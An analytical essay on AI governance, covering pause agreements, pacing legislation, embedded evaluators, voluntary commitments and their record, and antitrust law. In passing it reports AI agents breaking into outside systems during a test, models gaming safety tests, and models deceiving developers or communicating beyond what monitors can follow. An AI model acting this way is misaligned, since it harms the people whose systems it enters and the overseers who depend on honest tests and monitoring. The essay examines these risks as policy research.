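A pause agreement also creates new ways to cheat. A company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and the leader might try to trigger one to hold back its rivals. Developers could train their models to pass the tests without making them safer, so the auditor would have to keep its questions secret and change them often. Members might also keep improving their methods on small models during the pause, so the next large model could suddenly be much more capable than the last.

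Another problem with the notice to rivals is that it tells B, C and D that Heron has a powerful ability. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning that a rival is strong can lead a team to cut its precautions. B can do little with the news because it has to stop on the same day. But if the definition of "similar" lets C carry on, C learns of A's progress and has 75 days to act on it.

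The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 caused harm during a test, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. The attack is a clear counterexample to Alaga and Schuett's 2023 claim that most dangers would arise only after a developer released its model. Their paper does warn that some tests resemble experiments in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. A scheme written now would need rules for the testing itself, such as what the model can connect to and who monitors it.

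### Pressure, contract or law

The same five steps can rest on very different foundations. Alaga and Schuett describe four:

| | Who tests the models | Who tells the other developers | Who decides that work can resume | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | The developers, outsiders or both | The developer, by publishing the results | Each developer for itself | Reputation |
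| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The developers together | A contractual penalty |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Damages and reputation |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Fines |

Under public pressure alone, A could decide after a week that Heron was safe enough, and B might never have stopped. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the alternatives. They doubt that companies would sign a binding contract with one another, and they note that a company could still choose to break it and pay. They think the common auditor is the most promising option in the near term, since one organisation would apply the same tests to everyone and each company would sign only with the auditor. In the long run they want a legal duty, partly because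 no other version gives an elected government a say. According to Lawfare, the antitrust risk also varies with how firmly the companies commit themselves.

Developers would still have to want to join. *Response to “Coordinated pausing”* objects that companies afraid of falling behind need a clearer explanation of why the scheme's benefits to them would outweigh its drawbacks. A company that expects to win the race may not believe they would.

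### Amodei's three steps and five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), the most detailed proposal from inside the industry, sets out a plan in three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

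He would also use the extra time to study current models, which show the faults that worry researchers. He believes that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Those models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world.

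In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed outside testers would examine the models and could block internal training as well as release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and stop developers from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei had already asked in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should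 block dangerous AI* (2026).

The speed limit is the newest idea. AI companies have used their models for years in small ways to improve the next ones, so a ban would be hard to define. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion that companies instead be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

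This rule would matter most when AI was speeding up research most. If a company needs 180 days to build a new model with the help of the last one, a 90-day wait makes each generation take 50% longer. If AI cuts the work to 10 days, the same wait makes each generation take ten times as long. However fast the research becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four such generations a year, and a 60-day wait allows six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted by itself would allow 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of the commercial pressure on developers.

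Häggström considers the shorter period, 14 days, hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that people will lose control of AI after six more generations. A 14-day delay per generation would then add up to 84 days, and a 90-day delay to about a year and a half. The longer delay would give researchers substantial time, but Häggström wants the companies to stop altogether.

Both calculations generously assume that nothing else advances during the wait. Researchers could keep using the previous model, and a company might make many small improvements, none "significant" enough to trigger the wait. Anthropic's version lets staff use the new model immediately for safety and security work, but the line between safety and capability work is blurred. Alaga and Schuett cite training a model on human ratings of its answers, which began as a safety technique and also made models more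 useful. To enforce the rule, somebody would have to see what the new model was being used for.

### A credible pause and its substitutes

Amodei's proposals require less agreement than Anthropic had thought necessary a few months earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown or pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that no such verification, threshold or authority existed at the time.

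Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which comes from outside the companies, is a useful comparison because it fills in most of those blanks.

| | Credible pause (June 2026) | Pacing legislation (November 2026) | Coordinated pausing (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Frontier development | Models too capable for their safeguards, and the use of new models to improve the next ones | The model that failed, similar models and related publications |
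| What starts it | Not specified | A capability threshold, or the completion of a much more capable model | A failed test |
| What ends it | Not specified | Better safeguards, or the end of the waiting period | A stricter test |
| Who has to take part | Several leading developers in several countries | Companies at or near the frontier, under national law | Ideally every frontier developer |
| Who checks | Nobody yet | Embedded evaluators, and government or licensed testers | An auditor or a regulator |

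The two Anthropic documents are hard to reconcile on pausing. The June essay says that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet his last principle would require a company to stop training any model that was too capable for its safeguards. Legislation of this kind would stop one model at a time, so companies with better safeguards could continue, whereas a pause would stop them all. The legislation would therefore reward safety research more directly, but it would give less protection if the safeguards everyone relies on had the same flaw.

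### What an inspector could see

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. An ordinary auditor arrives on an agreed date and examines what the company has prepared. An embedded evaluator with a desk, a staff account and permission to attend meetings could notice that a manager had waived a safety check, or that researchers had started using a new model before the waiting period ended. Evaluators could also examine how a company trains its models, not just how the finished models behave. Before the Hugging Face attack, an outsider who could talk to OpenAI's different teams might have connected the early signs that the teams noticed separately.

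Supervisors worked inside the largest American banks for years before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. People who share an office with the staff they assess may come to see things as the staff do. A handful of evaluators also cannot follow thousands of employees, let alone the AI agents that now do much of the work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* raises the possibility that self-improving models will communicate in ways that people cannot understand, in which case access to every message would not help much. A company determined to cheat could also work in secret at another site or through a contractor.

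Records of computing use are a check on that sort of cheating. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of operations, and anyone who knows how many chips a company has can work out roughly how many operations it could perform. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the company could break it within a month by using all its chips, but customers would notice that its products had stopped working. If it secretly diverted a tenth of its chips, the forbidden run would take more than nine months, and an inspector would have that time to compare the company's logs with its electricity bills and chip purchases.

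These records show how much computing a company did, but much less about its purpose. Modern training often consists of having a model attempt tasks and scoring the results, which looks a lot like serving customers. A limit on computing also weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after two years a training run within the limit can match one that would have needed four times as much computing at the start.

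Inspectors also have to know that the model they tested is the one in use. OpenAI's documentation showed that the version of GPT-4 it released in 2023 differed from the version outsiders had examined. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the firm supplying the computing power could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed models. These are short codes calculated from all of a model's parameters, and changing even one parameter changes the code. Since developers update their models constantly, the fingerprints would often differ for innocent reasons. An auditor could instead give both versions the same secret questions and check whether the answers follow the same pattern, or require a new test before each major update.

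Ideas are the easiest part of AI development to hide, because a better training method may come from a few small experiments, use hardly any electricity and fit on a page. Anthropic observes that even large training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that their inputs have many ordinary uses. It therefore distinguishes detecting a violation from the harder task of verifying that there has been none. Inspectors verified the destruction of American and Soviet missiles under a 1987 treaty, but Anthropic notes that such regimes took decades to build.

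Developers can probably make fairly reliable promises about large training runs and releases, because inspectors can examine chips, bills and customers. Checking promises about how staff use a new model depends on embedded evaluators and on employees willing to report a breach. Promises to stop thinking about better methods are close to worthless, so it is uncertain how much time a pause would gain, even if everyone obeyed it.

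### Who decides, and what cheating costs

Whoever sets the threshold for a pause can decide which company has to stop and when. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. Amodei may be sincere, but a slowdown would hurt the leading company less than one in fourth place, and the leader would probably propose thresholds that suit its own models.

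The companies know most about their models, but each has a stake in what the checks find. An auditor is more neutral, though it may depend on the companies for fees and access, and the companies may be reluctant to let one private organisation stop work worth billions. A regulator can act for the public, but it may lack expertise or come under political pressure to overlook problems. It would be sensible for the company to report, an outside evaluator to measure and a public authority to decide. Amodei's legislation and the legal version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme both come close to this.

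Much depends on what happens if nobody decides whether to end a pause. Amodei's waiting period expires unless an agency extends it, so a company can proceed if the agency is slow or short of staff. Under coordinated pausing, work remains stopped until the auditor or regulator is satisfied. This is safer if the danger is real, but a nervous official could prolong the delay indefinitely, because nobody gets blamed for lost benefits such as a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. As a compromise, a pause could expire on a fixed date unless the authority published its reasons for continuing.

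The rules also need a penalty large enough that companies would expect to lose money by cheating. Suppose that each month's lead is worth $2 billion to a company, and that ignoring a pause would gain it three months, worth $6 billion. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching the breach, the penalty has to be more than $12 billion, and if they have only a 10% chance, more than $60 billion. Better inspection therefore allows a smaller penalty.

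A private contract can hardly impose a penalty this large. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying it to the company's revenue, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the loss it is meant to cover. The members could try to have cloud providers cut off computing power to a company that ignores a pause, but the largest developers own many of their data centres. A regulator has more options. For example, it could remove the advantage directly by making the company wait twice as long as the time it gained by ignoring the pause.

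### Why a law needs no agreement

Ice hockey players in the 1970s faced a problem similar to the developers'. Many thought helmets were sensible but played without one, because a helmet was a slight handicap and their opponents did not wear them. Rather than leave hundreds of players to negotiate a pact, the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for newcomers in 1979. Under the rule, players did not have to trust an opponent's promise or lose an advantage by wearing a helmet.

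A statute could do the same for AI developers. In the earlier assurance game, a company with four rivals, each 80% likely to hold back, was only 41% confident that all four would, which was not enough for it to hold back itself. A credible law that raised the figure for each rival to 95% would raise that confidence to 81%. The companies would only need to believe that the government would enforce the law against everyone. Because they could hold back without meeting, exchanging promises or revealing their plans, the law would also avoid most of the antitrust problem.

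The law can also change the behaviour of a company that prefers to race. In the earlier example, company A had the payoffs of an assurance game and company B those of a prisoner's dilemma, so both raced and got 2 each. Suppose a statute imposes an expected penalty of 1.5 on any company that races. B then does better by holding back whatever A does. It gets 3 rather than 2.5 if A holds back, and 1 rather than 0.5 if A races. A can work this out, so it holds back too and gets 4.

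Legislators can also act when a developer refuses to join a voluntary agreement. Any important company can block such an agreement by staying out, and the most reckless company is the least likely to sign.

But enforcement has to be believable. If the companies expect officials to excuse a favoured firm, or to drop the case when a foreign rival catches up, the expected penalty shrinks and each company again has to guess what the others will do. Legislation also takes time, and Alaga and Schuett warn that terms such as "frontier AI model" are hard to define in a way that lasts. A vague definition would reopen the argument over whether C's model was similar to Heron, this time in court. The law would also have to reach every developer that matters, which no single country can guarantee.

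Amodei does not want such a law to replace the other pressures on companies. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas, and that companies that obey the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The common minimum is what matters for the assurance problem, because a company that knows its rivals cannot legally fall below a certain standard can meet that standard without fear of losing the race. It would still take a risk by doing more.

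## What have developers agreed to so far, and have they kept to it?

Congress has not passed the kind of federal minimum that Amodei wants, so most limits on American frontier developers are promises they made themselves. Nearly all of these promises are about checking safety. A company says it will test a model, guard it, report on it or let an outsider examine it. Very few are about speed, so a company can carry out every check it has promised and still race, as long as its models pass.

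### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause, but none did. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), which released its first model that November.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect model parameters from theft and let third parties report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study the risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. None of the commitments would require a company to delay a release for longer than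 the tests took.

That same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining which risks from its models it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. This was the one early commitment that could have halted development, and the signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it.

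Developers have kept the Seoul commitments unevenly. METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025. xAI met the February deadline with a draft, then missed its own date for the final version by about three months. That August, sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking the commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish the model's safety results until weeks later. Google said it was honouring the commitments.

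The later changes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are harder to judge. The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, and both companies' policies now include such an exception. But companies could set their own thresholds under the Seoul text, so neither company clearly broke its word by rewriting them.

### What the scorecards found

The most careful study of compliance covers the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

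Companies did worst on protecting model parameters from theft, where the average was 17%. Of the 16 companies, 11 scored zero and the other five averaged a little over half. A zero means only that a company had published nothing the researchers could credit, and its security may still have been good. Companies have a decent reason to keep quiet, since describing their defences would help thieves. But then neither rivals nor other outsiders can tell a well-protected company from a careless one. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies say how they are meeting each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

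A high score is also little guide to how a company will handle dangers that nobody had in mind when the promises were made. OpenAI scored highest in 2025, and a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack began in an internal test, whereas the 2023 commitments mainly covered models intended for release.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the quality of the promises instead. They scored the twelve frameworks published after Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. So even companies that fully complied with their own frameworks would have fallen well short of these criteria.

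### Cooperation in practice

Developers have sometimes cooperated in practice as well as signing documents. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse models, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. The arrangement is sensible and requires little of its members, but it is hard to assess because they share most of this information in confidence.

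OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer and published the results in August. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

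These findings were useful, and the two competitors published them about each other without being legally compelled to. However, all the models were already on sale, and neither company had given the other any say over when its next model would come out.

### From the employees' letter to 12 September

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order offering a voluntary review of the models most capable of cyberattacks. Companies could give national security agencies early access, but the government gained no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders cannot check whether anyone is following it.

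By mid-July Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed at the end of the month, a few days after the Hugging Face attack became public. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and reports 1,224 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, say what should trigger a slowdown, or promise anything on their employers' behalf.

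The letter's modest request helps explain why so many people signed it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed it while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, although OpenAI said only that development would need to be paced "at some point in the future". Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording far too soft for a technology that might destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that it was vague but thought this was worth accepting to get so many senior signatures.

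The signatories were a small minority of staff at these companies. By one count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceXAI was notably absent.

On 12 September the heads of companies went further than their staff had. Amodei published his plan for pacing the frontier, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported a slower pace within hours. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the companies could in theory have slowed their own models at any time. They list the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from Trump. All four leaders had now said in public that development was too fast, which should make each a little more confident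 about the others. But they had endorsed a goal, and none of their companies had yet accepted a shared limit. (Four subscribers sued that month, alleging that the companies had in fact agreed to one.)

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

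The document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the four "layers of controls and audits" that follow:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also has to ensure that its models do not hack other systems or access them in unintended ways.
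2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

One important improvement on 2023 is that the controls apply during training, so they would cover an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the wording about hacking to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

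The Accord does nothing to slow AI development, even though the companies' own leaders had publicly called for a slowdown before the summit. It sets no waiting period, no cap on computing power and no level of capability at which work must stop. It also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", and that the companies are committed to them either way. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

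People interpreted the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI according to what they already wanted. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions unanswered. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

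The original text had no deadlines. In October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force soon told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

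On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety-monitoring team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the dates has passed yet, so it is too early to say whether the companies are keeping to the Accord, though outsiders can confirm whether a company has hired an auditor.

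Another set of commitments, the ten Dumfries House Principles, came out the same week. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories. The principles commit them to a "human-centred approach".

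### Letting outsiders in

Two agreements with evaluators in the autumn were more concrete. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with four organisations that examine AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI therefore has more organisations assessing it than Anthropic, which appears to allow one of the four a wider scope.

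This kind of access is harder to fake than a signature, and it goes further than the Accord, under which an auditor could visit once a year. Amodei describes the Accord as advocating similar steps, which overstates the similarity. But a right to publish is less useful if the company can cut the best evidence, and Anthropic cut most of it from METR's November review. Evaluators can also only report what they find, while the company still decides whether to stop.

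On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken several first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed legislation, steps he hopes to "formalize over time". They included the 14-day wait between generations of models. Anthropic could drop this commitment, as it dropped its earlier promise to pause, but hardly any other promise since 2023 has set a numerical limit on the speed of AI development.

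### Did anything slow?

OpenAI's pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face attack was a real slowdown, but it came before the September statements and did not result from any agreement.

On the day of the Accord, OpenAI presented many new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant designed to work more independently. According to Basu, the New York Times reported during Altman's speech that the company's executives had dismissed insiders' safety concerns months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

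In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, give some idea of how much models have improved. When the test appeared in March, people could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1%. According to figures in Mowshowitz's November reviews, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

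METR found a similar pattern earlier in the development process. On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) used these data to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, nine months produce about as much improvement as five years did before. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

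The September statements may still have had an effect. Developers train a model for months before they release it, so the November models mostly reflect earlier decisions. METR's calculation covers only one company, over a period that began long before September. A company could also have slowed down from the pace it would otherwise have reached and still be moving faster than before. If loss would otherwise have fallen ten and a half times faster, a company that cut its pace by a third would still show a sevenfold increase. We would learn more from the number of chips each company assigns to research, or from the training runs it postponed, but companies rarely publish either.

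The available evidence points to faster development in 2026. The companies had not promised to hold these models back, so they did not break a promise by releasing them. They could therefore score reasonably well on compliance alone, even though the risk from racing probably grew that year.

### What the law already requires

Some of the promises now overlap with frontier developers' legal duties in California, New York and the European Union. Both state laws apply mainly to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European duties cover models trained with more than roughly 10²⁵ operations.

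| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test models, then assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
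| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to keep a model off the market | No | No | Yes |

New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

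California's law lets the state enforce a company's own policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The law makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its commitments, but the company can still weaken them by changing its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

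The American fines are tiny compared with what a company can gain by hurrying. If a month's lead is worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, the company earns back a $1 million fine in about 22 minutes. European fines can reach 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, that is $1.8 billion, nearly the value of a month's lead.

All three laws are weaker on what happens before release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But its definition of a critical incident mostly covers events that kill or injure people, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a break-in during a security test might not count if nobody was hurt.

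## Would an agreement to slow down break competition law?

No law that now binds frontier developers limits how fast they can develop AI, so a shared limit would have to come from the companies themselves. US antitrust law restricts agreements that reduce competition, so competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking it. Amodei acknowledged this risk when he proposed a slower pace in September 2026. According to Huamani, he wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

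The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They can probably share reports of security flaws without a waiver. A contract to stop training models is much riskier, and a good motive might not make it legal.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the good and bad effects on competition. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped, perhaps by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

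A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", or in themselves. If two bakeries fix the price of bread, a court needs only proof that they agreed, even if the price was fair or the bakers meant well. The same rule normally applies to competitors who divide up customers or limit output. Judges have seen so many of these agreements do harm that they no longer examine whether each one did.

Under either approach, a violation requires an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by telephone and internet subscribers who had inferred a conspiracy because regional phone companies stayed out of one another's territories. Each company might have had its own reasons for not expanding. Similarly, a developer that decides alone to postpone a model does not violate Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

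An agreement need not be written down or even spoken. In a 1939 case, a Texas cinema chain had sent eight film distributors a letter asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each knew that the others had received the same request. The distributors went along with it, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to establish an agreement.

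The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million people pay $20 a month for AI services, and an illegal slowdown makes those services worth 5% less than they would have been. Customers would lose $600 million over a year, so the damages would be $1.8 billion. A court can make any one of the companies in the agreement pay the whole amount.

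### Why a pause resembles a cartel

A joint pause takes the form of an output restriction, in which companies that would otherwise compete agree to supply less. If all the brickmakers in a region agree to shut a kiln for the winter, for example, fewer bricks reach the market, the price rises, and the brickmakers earn more for less work. During a pause, AI companies' customers might not pay higher prices, but they would pay the same for an older model, and the companies would save money they would have spent on racing. Felstead warns that if a court classified a pause as an output restriction, the pause would be illegal per se, meaning the court would never consider the reasons for it.

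Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to limits on televised college football, because teams cannot offer games unless they agree on some rules, but it still struck down the limits under the rule of reason. AI developers have a weaker claim to this exception, since a company can sell a model without its rivals' cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. That would make a court more likely to assess a pause under the rule of reason, though not necessarily to uphold it.

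### Is safety a defence?

The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers once barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would encourage shoddy work, which could endanger the public. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition served the public, and that judges could not exempt a profession because they thought competition there was harmful.

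The court did not need to decide whether the engineers were right about the danger. It noted that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if badly made, and said that exempting dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. AI developers' main reason for joint restraint is that competition makes everyone less careful, and a court may reject that argument even if it holds in game theory.

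Felstead suggests that a court could still be more lenient with an agreement on AI, because the risks are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. A client can ask about an engineer's record before hiring one, but a person killed by an AI-designed virus may never have dealt with the developer. The distinction is imperfect, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer.

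The companies might do better to argue that the restraint is narrow. The engineers banned competitive bidding on simple projects as well as complicated ones, whereas a pause could apply only to models that had failed a test and end when they passed. The companies would remain free to compete in every other way. But a court would reach this argument only if it applied the rule of reason and was willing to consider safety at all.

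Another possibility is to regulate the people who build AI instead of the companies. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* proposes that a professional body, comparable to a medical or bar association, forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Courts might judge such a rule under the rule of reason if it corrected a market failure and did not directly affect prices or output. The article does not claim that the rule would survive. The engineers also had a professional body, and a rule strict enough to stop a training run would closely resemble a limit on output.

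### The carmakers and the smog

Companies can use joint work on a public problem to conceal an agreement to delay the solution. In the 1950s, American carmakers began researching air pollution from cars together and agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charge. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing, including by agreeing to install new controls only on dates they had set together.

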